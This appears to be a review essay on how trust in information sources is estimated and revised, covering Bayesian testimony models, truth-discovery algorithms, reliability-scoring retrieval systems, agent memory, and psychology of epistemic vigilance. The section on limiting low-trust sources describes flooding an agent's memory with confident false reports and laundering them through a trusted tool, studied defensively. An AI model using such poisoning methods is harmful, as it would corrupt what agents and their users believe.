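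Dependent reports can still be useful. If the evidence is technical and easy to misread, a second expert's independent reading of the same data helps. A source that contradicts an earlier report after seeing it may sometimes be more informative than one that never saw it. Vallinder and Olsson discuss a case in which many people believe in global warming because they all defer to one expert. Their agreement still seems to provide some evidence, but a model can't measure how much if it either multiplies all the reports as if they were independent or treats them as a single report.

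The agents in the network simulations combined all their neighbours' reports by multiplication, which treated the neighbours as independent although they had been talking to each other. One piece of evidence could therefore reach an agent by several routes and count each time. Hahn and colleagues say that communication fosters polarisation through this double-counting. Vallinder and Olsson acknowledge that the independence assumption becomes less realistic the longer agents communicate, and that an agent updates again whenever a neighbour repeats itself. To solve this, they interpret each message as announcing a new, independent reason for the claim. This makes the mathematics correct, but it fits few real conversations and hardly any reposts.

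Young, Madsen and De-Wit (2025) argue in *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence* that Bayesian agents' beliefs can diverge solely because they disagree about which sources are independent. Suppose ten news outlets assert a claim and two deny it, each outlet is right 65% of the time, and two readers start with a probability of 0.5 that the claim is true. A reader who takes all twelve outlets to be independent ends up at 0.99. A reader who is sure that the ten reprinted one agency's story counts them as one report against two denials, and ends up at 0.35.

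## Systems that revise source scores as they run

Working systems rarely do the full Bayesian calculation for every source and claim. Most use a shortcut called truth discovery, which starts with a guess about how accurate each source is, uses the guesses to judge which claims are true, uses those judgments to correct the guesses, and repeats. Recent retrieval systems follow similar steps but differ in where the judgments come from.

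### Estimating claims and sources in turn

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when the true answers are unknown. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure" and which alternates between estimating the hidden answers and estimating the error rates.

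At Google, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied the idea to websites. The basic version of their method takes the current accuracies, treats the sources as independent, and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each possible answer to a question. It then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the claims it makes. If source *s* makes *n* claims *c*, its new accuracy is

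$$A_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} P(c).$$

Suppose three drug databases answer the same five yes-or-no questions about interactions. Each starts with an accuracy of 0.8, Dong and colleagues' default. Database C differs from the other two on questions 1 and 3, B on questions 2 and 4, and A on question 5.

| Round | Probability of A's answers to questions 1–4 | Probability of A's answer to question 5 | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and of C |
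|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| After many more | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The first round is a majority vote, so A is outvoted on question 5. But A was outvoted only once, while B and C were outvoted twice each, so A gets the highest estimated accuracy. That is enough to reverse the answer to question 5 in the second round, which lowers the estimates for B and C further. A's estimated accuracy eventually reaches 1, even though nobody checked the answers to any of the five questions. If the databases had started at 0.2, the same steps would have brought A's estimate to 0. A full posterior would have stayed uncertain, because many combinations of accuracies fit five answers.

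Dong and colleagues ran a fuller version on 2.8 billion facts that programs had extracted from the web. It also estimates how often those programs misread a page, since misreadings are much more common than errors on the pages themselves. The starting values mattered here too. When the researchers set them using Freebase, a large database of facts, the squared error of the claims' probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. (Freebase also supplied much of the answer key, which probably flatters this result.)

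The system scored 5.6 million websites. The researchers examined 100 random sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's standing based on the links to it. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The accuracy score evidently measures something PageRank doesn't. But a site can still raise its score with easy facts, as when a site about Hindi films mostly states that the films are in Hindi. Twelve of the 100 sites failed the check because too few of their facts were interesting.

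Dong and colleagues left copying between websites unsolved at that scale. AI agents that share an underlying model pose a similar problem because they make the same mistakes. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026), 13 agents answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Six of the agents used the same weak model and were right 43% to 49% of the time. Four others used versions of a stronger model and were right 76% to 83% of the time. Standard truth-discovery methods treated agreement among the six weak agents as a sign of accuracy, ranked them as the most reliable, and did worse than a simple majority vote.

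Berti-Equille's remedy gives each member of a group of *k* related agents about 1/*k* of a vote. This gave the correct answer on 71.6% of 160 questions, compared with 62.4% for majority voting. On 10,000 questions, the figures were 70.7% and 67.4%. But the remedy does harm when the largest group is the best one, and Berti-Equille found no statistic that could show whether this was the case without known answers. When 20 questions with known answers were available, choosing the agent that did best on them beat every method of combining answers on three of the four benchmarks.

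### Retrieval systems that score their sources

Several recent systems apply source scores to retrieval-augmented generation. RA-RAG, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024), scores sources by comparing them with each other before anyone uses the system. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) revises scores after each answer and stores them on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single administrator can alter. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) scores types of source, such as government pages or blogs. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) scores individual documents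 and spreads feedback on a few of them to the rest.

| System | First score | Feedback | How the score changes | Where it enters the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 1 for every source | Agreement with a weighted vote of all the sources | Recomputed from the share of answers that agree | Choice of sources and weight of their votes |
| Lu and colleagues | 10 for every source | A verdict on the final answer | Goes up or down by the document's contribution | Ranking of documents |
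| Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon | Set by hand, from 0.30 for AI-generated text to 0.95 for peer-reviewed work | An answer key | Small steps up or down, between 0.10 and 1 | Multiplies the document's relevance |
| Li and Chen | Based on links to other documents | Verdicts on some of the documents | Recomputed for all documents together | Ranking of documents, and a note in the prompt |

Only RA-RAG revises source scores without outside verdicts. For each test question, a language model answers separately from each source's documents, and a weighted vote picks the winning answer. If a share *w* of a source's answers match the winning ones, its new weight is *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. The vote is then repeated with the new weights.

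The researchers had to stop sources from getting credit for the model's own knowledge. When a source's documents were irrelevant to a question, Llama 3 still answered correctly from memory 26% of the time. A filter that discarded answers that the documents didn't support reduced this to 4%.

In one simulation, Hwang and colleagues used nine sources, each of which was right either 90% or 10% of the time. With seven bad sources, majority voting answered 32.7% of the questions correctly and RA-RAG answered 55.8%, the same as a vote that used the sources' true reliabilities. Cross-checking worked despite the bad majority because each bad source picked one of nine false answers at random, so the bad sources rarely agreed. If the bad sources had been seven websites repeating the same myth, they would probably have received the highest scores.

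Hwang and colleagues' test on real sources is more informative. They collected fact-checked claims by two politicians and posts by one account on X, and had the system look up each claim in Google News. It estimated the three sources' reliability at 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from the fact-checks. Politicians' disputed claims get plenty of news coverage, some of which may report the fact-checks themselves. The researchers acknowledge that specialised topics offer fewer references to check against. Their system computes its scores in advance, so a hacked account would keep its good score until the next update. They call for an online version that revises scores continuously.

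Lu and colleagues' system revises its scores with use. Each source that supplied a document gains points if the answer is correct and loses them if it is wrong, in proportion to how much the document contributed. In one test, the researchers gave six sources the same documents but replaced some of the correct-answer words with random ones, in shares that ranged from none to all across the sources. After 500 questions of practice, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 46.6% of questions correctly, compared with 37.4% without scores and 49.0% with clean documents. The clean source's share of the retrieved documents rose from about 40% to over 80%.

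In a second test, each source held different documents, and the scores raised accuracy only from 34.4% to 37.4%. A high score could push an irrelevant page from a good source above a relevant page from a worse one.

Adding and subtracting points also discards information that the two counts of a Beta distribution would preserve. Suppose each verdict is worth one point. A source with 10 correct answers and no errors and a source with 110 correct answers and 100 errors both have a score of 20. With a Beta(1,1) prior, the mean trust would be 0.92 for the first source and 0.52 for the second.

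A rule can also raise trust in a source just for being more accurate than the others. In *Optimization with Multi-sourced Information and Unknown Reliability* (2025), sources make numerical predictions. After each event, trust rises for the source with the smallest error and falls for the one with the largest. The most accurate source gains trust even if all the predictions are poor.

Another weakness is that a system learns only about the sources it retrieves. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon ran ten queries in a row on a collection of 120 health documents, with simulated feedback that was always right. The score for peer-reviewed work rose from 0.95 to the maximum of 1, while blogs, user posts and AI-generated pages kept their starting scores because they never reached the top five results. An excellent blog's score therefore could not rise unless the system sometimes retrieved the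 blog anyway.

The scores that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon set by hand raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. The scores were less effective against ten false documents that the researchers planted in the collection. The share of these in the top five fell only from 32% to 28% on average, and it rose for two of the ten queries. With so few queries, neither result is strong evidence of how the scores would perform in a real search system.

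### Spreading feedback to related documents

Li and Chen's method tries to make a little feedback go further. It links documents that come from the same source or support each other, and separately links documents that contradict each other. Let *τ*<sub>*i*</sub> be the trust in document *i*, between 0 and 1, and let *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the confidence in a link. The method chooses the trust values that minimise

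$$\sum_{\text{support}} w_{ij}(\tau_i-\tau_j)^2+\sum_{\text{conflict}} w_{ij}(\tau_i+\tau_j-1)^2+\lambda\sum_{\text{rated}}(\tau_i-y_i)^2,$$

where *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is close to 1 for a document that someone rated reliable and close to 0 for one rated unreliable. The number *λ* sets the importance of the ratings. If a user marks a vaccine guideline as reliable, the first term pulls up a page that supports it, and the second pushes down a forum post that contradicts it. The post in turn pulls down other posts from the same forum, even if they are about something else.

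In tests with ratings for 30% of the documents, the system answered 31% of questions correctly without trust scores, 36% when it used the ratings without spreading them to other documents, and 49% when it spread them. The 49% figure is too favourable because the researchers invented the documents' sources, which the collections did not record. They gave each source either only true documents or only false ones, so a single rating revealed the quality of the whole group. Without these source links, spreading ratings through agreement and contradiction alone still raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 44%.

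The method also did better with ratings than without them even when 40% of the ratings were wrong. But the wrong ratings were random, and people's mistakes about a popular myth would mostly be in the same direction.

Once the links were built, recomputing trust for about a thousand documents took less than half a second, so the system could update trust after each new rating. Building the links took between 10 and 18 minutes, because a language model had to compare the documents in pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, so a system handling millions of documents would need to skip most of the comparisons.

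All of these retrieval systems except RA-RAG need correct verdicts. In the experiments these came from datasets with known answers, but in ordinary use they would have to come from somewhere else. Lu and colleagues suggest asking users, but someone who asks whether two drugs interact usually doesn't know, and may approve an answer because it sounds right. Sources that agree with what users already believe would then score higher. This is belief-based updating with the users' beliefs in place of the system's. A pharmacist's answers to twenty well-chosen questions may be more useful than thousands of such ratings.

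### An agent's memory of conflicting reports

An AI agent that works for someone over many sessions also has to decide what to remember when reports conflict. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) studied this with a memory system called Nous. For each attribute of a person or thing, such as someone's employer, Nous stores a probability for every value it has encountered. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each report.

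At first the Bayesian calculation seemed useless. On 385 questions about long conversations, Singh replaced it with a rule that keeps the latest value. The share of answers that a language model judged correct rose from 69.6% to 72.5%, and a stricter measure of word overlap hardly changed. Most facts in these conversations came up only once or never alternated between values, so there was little conflict to resolve.

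Singh then tested the Bayesian updating rule alone, on artificial sequences of conflicting reports. When the rule treated every report as equally reliable, it identified the current value 67.1% of the time, compared with 73.5% for keeping the latest value. When it used each source's true reliability, it was right 100% of the time, compared with 74.3% for keeping the latest value and 48.2% for choosing the most frequent value.

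Using one constant reliability for every source is not enough. Suppose a memory records a patient's dose, either 5 mg or 10 mg, and treats every report as 80% reliable. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so three reports of 5 mg make the odds 64 to 1 in its favour. If the doctor then raises the dose to 10 mg and reports it once, the odds only drop to 16 to 1, and the memory still favours 5 mg. A rule that always keeps the latest value would have been right. Now suppose the first three reports came from a relative with a reliability of 0.6, and the last from the doctor with a reliability of 0.95. The relative's reports make the odds about 3.4 to 1 for 5 mg, and the doctor's report changes them to about 5.6 to 1 for 10 mg. If the relative then repeated the old dose, the memory would still favour 10 mg, while the latest-value rule would go back to 5 mg.

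The perfect score shows that the rule works well when given correct reliabilities, but not that it can find them. Singh next had a language model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording. On average, it gave confident statements 0.95 and hedged ones, with phrases such as "I think", 0.23. Using these estimates, the memory answered 100% of the questions correctly in four kinds of artificial scenario. Keeping the latest value scored 67%, and a language model that read all the original statements scored 90%.

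In all four, Singh had made the confident statements true. In a fifth kind, where speakers hedged true statements and made false ones confidently, the memory was wrong every time, while keeping the latest value was right 42% of the time. People are often confidently wrong about medicine, so it matters how often real conversations resemble the fifth kind. Singh says the most important next step is a test on real dialogue.

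Nous also differs from the retrieval systems because it updates its beliefs but not its trust in sources. If a source has been wrong ten times and its eleventh report is just as confident, Nous assigns it the same reliability as before. Keeping a pair of Beta counts for each source would fix this if the agent eventually learned which reports were right.

### Limiting what a low-trust source can change

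Anyone can write confidently. Singh wrote false statements in the style of "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB", and the language model gave them an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore limited the effect of wording by the report's provenance, meaning the channel it came through:

$$r = \min(\text{provenance}, \text{wording}).$$

Hedging can still lower the reliability of a statement from a trusted channel, but confident wording can't raise a web page's statement above the reliability limit for web pages.

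In a simulation, a memory received four true reports from a trusted channel, then an attacker sent it up to 50 false ones through a channel with a limit of 0.2. The false reports never changed the memory's belief. The same attack always succeeded against a memory that kept the latest value, against one that judged reports by their wording, and, once the attacker had sent ten false reports, against a majority count.

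The protection holds against any number of reports from channels with a limit of 0.5 or less, but 50 reports can defeat it if the limit is above about 0.55. With two possible values, a report with reliability *r* multiplies the odds of the value it gives by *r*/(1 − *r*). At 0.5 this factor is 1, so a million reports change nothing. At 0.55 it is about 1.22, so 50 reports multiply the odds of a false value by roughly 23,000. Four trusted reports with a reliability of 0.9 multiply the odds of the true value by only 6,561, so the false value ends up more probable. At 0.51, the attacker would need about 220 reports to outweigh the same four. An attacker who can send enough reports can therefore overcome any limit above 0.5.

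The safe limit is lower when there are more than two possible values. Singh's rule spreads the remaining probability, 1 − *r*, evenly over the other values. With *k* values, a report multiplies the odds on its value against any one rival by

$$\frac{r\,(k-1)}{1-r},$$

which equals 1 when *r* = 1/*k*. With ten possible databases, a report through a channel with a limit of 0.2 would multiply the false value's odds by 2.25, and a flood of reports would succeed. A designer who uses this formula should therefore set the limit according to the number of possible values.

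The limit also blocks true corrections. When Singh sent correct reports through a channel with a limit of 0.3, accuracy on the conflict tests fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest scenarios. With two possible values, a reliability of 0.3 means that the memory treats the channel as wrong more often than right, so a true correction lowers the probability assigned to the correct value. Raising every reliability below the neutral point to that point would make the memory ignore the channel instead of favoring the opposite of each report, but it would still miss the correction.

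The scheme depends on knowing where a report originally came from. If the attacker's text passes through a tool that the agent trusts, and the memory records the tool as its source, the attack succeeds every time. The attack fails again if the text keeps the low limit of its original source at every step. Singh tested this only by assuming that the origin was known, and did not build a way to track it. Singh also set the channels' limits in advance and did not try to have the system learn them.

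### Changing what the model learns

These retrieval and memory systems change which documents the language model reads, how much each one counts, or what it finds in its memory, without changing its parameters. This makes corrections quick, since an operator can lower a site's score the same day, but the model keeps anything it learned from the site in pretraining.

Capstick, Palermo and colleagues (2022), in *Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability*, do use changing trust to control learning. Their method, Loss Adapted Plasticity, starts by treating all sources alike. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn consistent patterns before they memorise errors, which means that unreliable sources have higher prediction penalties early in training. At each step, the method compares a source's recent average penalty with that of the other sources. A counter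 *C* goes up by one if the source's penalty is well above theirs, and down by one, but never below zero, if it isn't. With the standard settings, the method then multiplies the source's influence on the parameters by

$$1-\tanh^2(0.005\,C).$$

This factor is 0.79 when the counter reaches 100, 0.42 at 200 and 0.07 at 400. A source that stops standing out regains its influence as the counter falls.

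Capstick and colleagues tested the method on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with the data divided among ten sources. When four of the sources had random labels, the method raised accuracy from 65.0% to 72.0%. When those four sources had shuffled words instead, the method made no difference, because a classifier can still recognise a negative review from words such as "bad". The networks were small and learned from labelled examples. The results therefore don't show what would happen when pretraining a language model, where sources differ in subject and style as well as accuracy, and a page of advanced mathematics is hard to predict even if every line is correct.

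The method needs no correct answers, but like other methods that judge trust without them, it would rate accurate sources as unreliable if most sources shared a myth. Capstick and colleagues also warn that data from minority groups can look like noise. The method can only reduce how much the model learns from a source in later steps, not remove what it has already learned, and it stops adjusting when training ends.

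## How people decide whom to believe

When a neighbour or a newspaper tells people something, they have no reliability scores to consult and often never find out whether it was true. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that reduce the risk of being misinformed by checking both the speaker and what the speaker says.

Sperber and colleagues start from what speakers and listeners each gain from a conversation. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so we might even benefit from trusting their competence blindly. The greater danger is that their interests may differ from ours. A listener normally benefits from a message only if it is true, while a speaker benefits if it has the intended effect, whether or not it is true. If listeners believed everything, speakers would often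 gain by deceiving them, and listening could do them more harm than good. Since people communicate constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners adjust their trust well enough for both sides to gain on average.

This kind of vigilance is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also keep a low-level watch for anyone absent-minded or aggressive, mostly without noticing.

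### Checking the speaker and the claim

A reliable informant must know the topic (competence) and intend to share that knowledge with this audience (benevolence). In one of the paper's examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but she is less reliable when she is selling one. Ideally, then, listeners would adjust their trust for each topic, audience and situation. That takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions.

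People judge very quickly whether a stranger seems trustworthy. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which people saw strangers' faces for a tenth of a second. Their judgments of trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.73 with judgments made without a time limit, though this doesn't show that the quick judgments were right. Even trained observers find it hard to detect lies from how people act, including lies told by three-year-olds.

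Listeners can also judge the claim itself. A valid proof is convincing even from a liar, and "I am mute" is false whoever says it aloud. Most claims are less clear-cut, so listeners have to compare them with their other beliefs. Searching everything they know would take far too long, but Sperber and colleagues propose that understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind, so noticing a contradiction with one of them takes little extra effort. Listeners can still miss a false claim if the belief that contradicts it doesn't come to mind.

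The two checks interact when a claim contradicts something the listener believes. Suppose you think that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Medical training takes years, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil's profession. If you were only guessing that he is a doctor, you would drop the guess, and if Lucy were a drunk stranger, you would ignore her. If you are confident in both Lucy and your belief, you have to think it over. The Bayesian models express this link between belief and trust in equations, whereas Sperber and colleagues expect people to make little more than the smallest revision that removes the conflict.

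A speaker who expects to meet distrust can offer reasons. For example, Andy has just doubted that Steve has a new girlfriend, but Barbara believes he does. She mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy has to take her word for the visits unless he has noticed them, but he can judge for himself whether they suggest a girlfriend. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, two of the paper's co-authors, argue that reasoning exists mainly for producing and evaluating arguments. They say this explains why people are so good at finding support for views they already hold.

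### Children who track a speaker's record

Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop responding to alarm calls from an individual that has given a series of false alarms, although they may just be treating the calls as noise rather than judging the caller unreliable. Researchers can test whether children who see someone make an error about one thing trust that person less about another.

In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) introduced three- and four-year-olds to one person who named familiar objects correctly and another who named them incorrectly. Both people then offered names for objects the children didn't know. Children who consistently identified which person had been reliable or unreliable preferred the new names from the reliable one.

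Most real informants are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, therefore varied how often each speaker was right. In their first experiment, 41 children watched films of two women naming four familiar objects, such as a spoon or a bottle. The women then gave conflicting made-up names, such as "toma" and "gobi", to four unfamiliar objects. The table shows how often the children accepted the more accurate woman's name for an object, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

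| Accuracy of the two women | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |

The younger children apparently distrusted anyone who had made a single mistake. When both women had made one, they had no preference, and some of them objected that neither woman was very good at answering. The Bovens–Hartmann model would behave the same way, since one known error rules out a perfect source. The older children seemed to compare how often each woman had been wrong. A second experiment with 57 children supported this: four-year-olds also tended to accept names from a woman who was right 75% of the time over one who was right 25%.

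These samples were small, and four-year-olds did worse in later research. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* (2021) pooled four studies with 374 children. Four-year-olds identified the more accurate informant 49% of the time and accepted that informant's answer 46% of the time, both no better than chance. By age seven the figures were 88% and 59%. The informants in these studies differed in how wrong they were, so the task wasn't identical, but the age at which children start to compare imperfect speakers remains uncertain. The seven-year-olds' results also show that children don't always accept the answer of the person they know is more accurate.

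Tracking errors doesn't seem to require an understanding of why people make them. Pasquini and colleagues also showed the children a crayon box that contained candles and asked what someone who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. Eighteen children got every such question wrong, which suggests they didn't yet understand that people can hold false beliefs. These children still favoured the more accurate woman more often than chance when she had made no mistakes, but not when she had made one.

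Young children are especially inclined to believe what people tell them. Jaswal and colleagues (2010), in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, had an adult mislead three-year-olds about where a sticker was, either by telling them or by placing an arrow on the wrong spot. All the children searched in the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow quickly learned to search in the opposite place, but those who heard the false statement kept believing it. The children could evidently learn that a signal was consistently wrong, but didn't apply this to speech.

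By about age five, children take a stranger's errors into account when deciding whether to trust them, even outside the laboratory. In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* (2025), strangers asked children aged three to six to leave with them. When the stranger's information was inaccurate, most of the five- and six-year-olds refused. Accuracy had less effect on the younger children.

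### How unlikely claims affect trust

The children in these studies could see that a spoon was not a duck, but adults often hear claims they can't check. The Bayesian models predict that an unlikely claim should lower trust in its source even when the listener can't check it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested this prediction, along with the source's effect on how much people believe the claim.

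Participants read short scenarios in which a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommended either a plausible cough remedy (drinking plenty of fluids) or an unlikely one (valium). On a scale from 0 to 10, one group rated the claim before and after learning who had made it, and another rated the source before and after learning what the source had claimed. The researchers first tested mostly university staff and students, then repeated the experiments with online workers.

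| Average change in rating | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, after a reliable source made it | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Claim, after an unreliable source made it | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Source, after a likely claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Source, after an unlikely claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

The last result in the second sample was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with a clear drop, no change or a small rise. The claims may have surprised these participants less. Similar people rated the "unlikely" claims 4.31 out of 10 beforehand, compared with 2.96 in the first sample.

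Participants in both samples believed a claim less after an unreliable source asserted it, so they treated the source's assertion as evidence against the claim. That fits Olsson's model, which allows for anti-reliable sources, better than it fits the Bovens–Hartmann model. However, participants rated how "convincing" a claim was, which isn't quite the same as how probable they thought it was, and there were only five or six scenarios.

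A last experiment tested 416 people without mentioning reliability to them. Participants read that Michael had told someone about a cough remedy and later said that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated the second claim 0.64 points lower when the first was unlikely than when it was likely. They had apparently revised their trust in Michael without prompting and applied it to a new subject.

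Agreement from other sources can restore trust. In a standard example of the Bovens–Hartmann model, trust in an economist who predicts something unlikely drops from 0.50 to 0.25. It recovers to 0.35 when a second independent economist agrees and to 0.42 when a third does. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) reports the same fall and recovery in people's ratings. Trust dropped again when participants learned that the sources shared a background, such as the same poor school. *Reasoning about dissent* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2019) describes an earlier version of this experiment, in which participants also revised their trust in the first source, although that source had said nothing more.

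### Inferring motives and slant

A speaker's motive affects how much a listener should learn from a statement. Suppose Joan praises 95% of the good prints she is selling and 80% of the poor ones. If a print has a 50% chance of being good, her praise raises that chance only to 54%. Her criticism would lower it to 20%, because she rarely criticises what she is trying to sell.

People who don't know the motive can use this reasoning only if they learn the pattern from experience. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues studied how well people do this in *Mechanisms of mistrust* (2025). Participants imagined living on an alien planet where they had to decide whether a blue or a green policy was better. In each round, they saw which policy each of a news station's five experts endorsed. The experts at one station were right 75% of the time, those at another were guessing, and those at a third were right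 only 25% of the time, so their advice was useful if reversed. The fourth station was biased. Its experts were right 90% of the time when blue was better but only 50% of the time when green was.

A group of 123 adults were shown the right answer after every round. Within 28 rounds per station, they had mostly learned to follow the helpful station, give less weight to the guessing one and, on average, go against the misleading one. They had more trouble adjusting for the biased station. When three of its five experts endorse blue, the probability that blue is better is only 19%, because more of them would usually endorse blue if it were better. The participants' average estimate was close to 50%.

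Another 111 adults saw the opinions of a second, fairly reliable panel instead of the right answer. At first, the misleading station led them to do worse than chance. They learned to discount it, but on average showed no sign of noticing the biased station's slant. This condition is more realistic because people usually check one outlet against another. The results suggest that people can learn from such checks when a source is misleading, but may not notice when one is biased.

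Knowing a speaker's motives could help when their record alone is hard to interpret. *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (2025) used a computational model to study how people judge informants who speak one after another, when later speakers may be following earlier ones. Participants generally assumed that speakers said what they privately believed unless they had a strong reason to think otherwise. They became more vigilant when a speaker might be seeking social favour. Earlier studies had given mixed evidence on whether people discount agreement among informants who speak in sequence, perhaps because nothing in those studies suggested that the speakers had a motive to agree.

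### Keeping the claim and forgetting the source

These judgments are little help later if a person remembers the claim but not who made it. Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for working out where a memory came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, argued that people usually infer the source from features of the memory, such as how much visual detail it contains, rather than retrieving a label that names it, and that they sometimes get it wrong. A person may remember a claim about sleep and credit it to a doctor because it sounds medical, much as a language model without source labels infers a text's author from its style.

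The effect of a source's credibility can also fade over time. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. Kelman and Hovland (1953) found that reminding people of the source restored the difference. People had evidently kept some information about the source but were no longer using it to judge the claim.

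People can remember who is reliable for longer than they remember who said what. Corriveau (2012) reports that three- and four-year-olds still prefer the more accurate informant a week later. But remembering who is reliable doesn't help people judge a claim if they have forgotten who made it. For example, a person can remember that a neighbour exaggerates and forget that a particular story came from the neighbour.

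People may also fail to take in a label. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about invented words, such as "A Monishna is a star", followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. When participants were distracted while reading FALSE, they tended to remember the statement as true. Gilbert concluded that people accept what they understand and reject it only afterwards. But it didn't matter to anyone whether these statements were false. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov later used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

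Repetition also makes people more likely to believe a claim, even when it is false, which is known as the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, students rated the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Their ratings rose for the statements that were repeated each time, whether true or false, but not for new ones. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Familiarity is a reasonable clue when separate sources repeat a claim, but people can't tell from familiarity alone whether they heard the claim from many sources or many times from the same one.

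Knowledge and warnings only partly protect people from believing repeated falsehoods. Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted facts that participants knew. *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018) found that seeing a false headline once made it seem more accurate later, even if a label said that fact-checkers disputed it. Repetition did not have this effect on the implausible claim that the Earth is a perfect square. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, warnings on training documents also gave AI models only partial protection, and worked least well against plausible falsehoods.

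### Whether people are gullible

Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool. He argues that propaganda and political campaigns change few minds and work mainly when they agree with what people already think. Many false beliefs also have little effect on behaviour. For example, in 2016 many Americans said they believed a Washington pizzeria was hiding abused children, but only one man went there with a gun to free them. According to a web note on his theory of *open vigilance*, Mercier thinks people more often err by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. On this view, a parent who refuses a vaccine has mainly failed to trust the right source.

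The experiments support this only in part. People do discount poor sources without being told to, but three-year-olds keep believing a speaker who misleads them, and adults overlook slant. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* also describes groups that seem to give up their usual vigilance and make dissenters unwelcome. Mercier's theory has to account for such groups. One possible explanation is that their members gain something other than accurate beliefs.

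Another objection is that most testimony is reliable, but not because listeners are vigilant. Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, drew on research into lie detection and animal signals to argue that testimony is reliable mainly because speakers are honest. In Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review, people distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If 95% of statements are honest and a listener judges both lies and truths correctly 54% of the time, about 96% of the statements the listener accepts are honest. That is less than one percentage point better than accepting every statement.

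Sperber (2013) replied, in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, that honesty is largely an effect of vigilance. A liar who is caught loses credibility, so most people find it safer to tell the truth, which leaves listeners few lies to catch. This is compatible with the 54% figure, because participants in lie-detection studies usually judge strangers without knowing their record or being able to check the facts. Outside the laboratory, listeners can find out about a lie later and tell others.

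The two sides agree that people are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, but disagree about what would happen if listeners stopped checking. No experiment described here removes vigilance from a whole community for long enough to find out. Anonymous writing online is somewhat closer to that situation, since a writer who can change names has less reputation to lose. If Sperber is right, readers can't rely on ordinary levels of honesty there.

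### Whether testimony needs independent support

Philosophers also disagree about when a listener is entitled to believe a speaker. Reductionists hold that testimony gives knowledge only if other evidence, ultimately from perception or inference, supports accepting it. John Locke wrote in 1690 that other people's opinions make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. Anti-reductionists such as Thomas Reid and Tyler Burge reply that people may believe what others tell them unless they have reason not to. Some add that words could have acquired shared meanings only if most statements were true.

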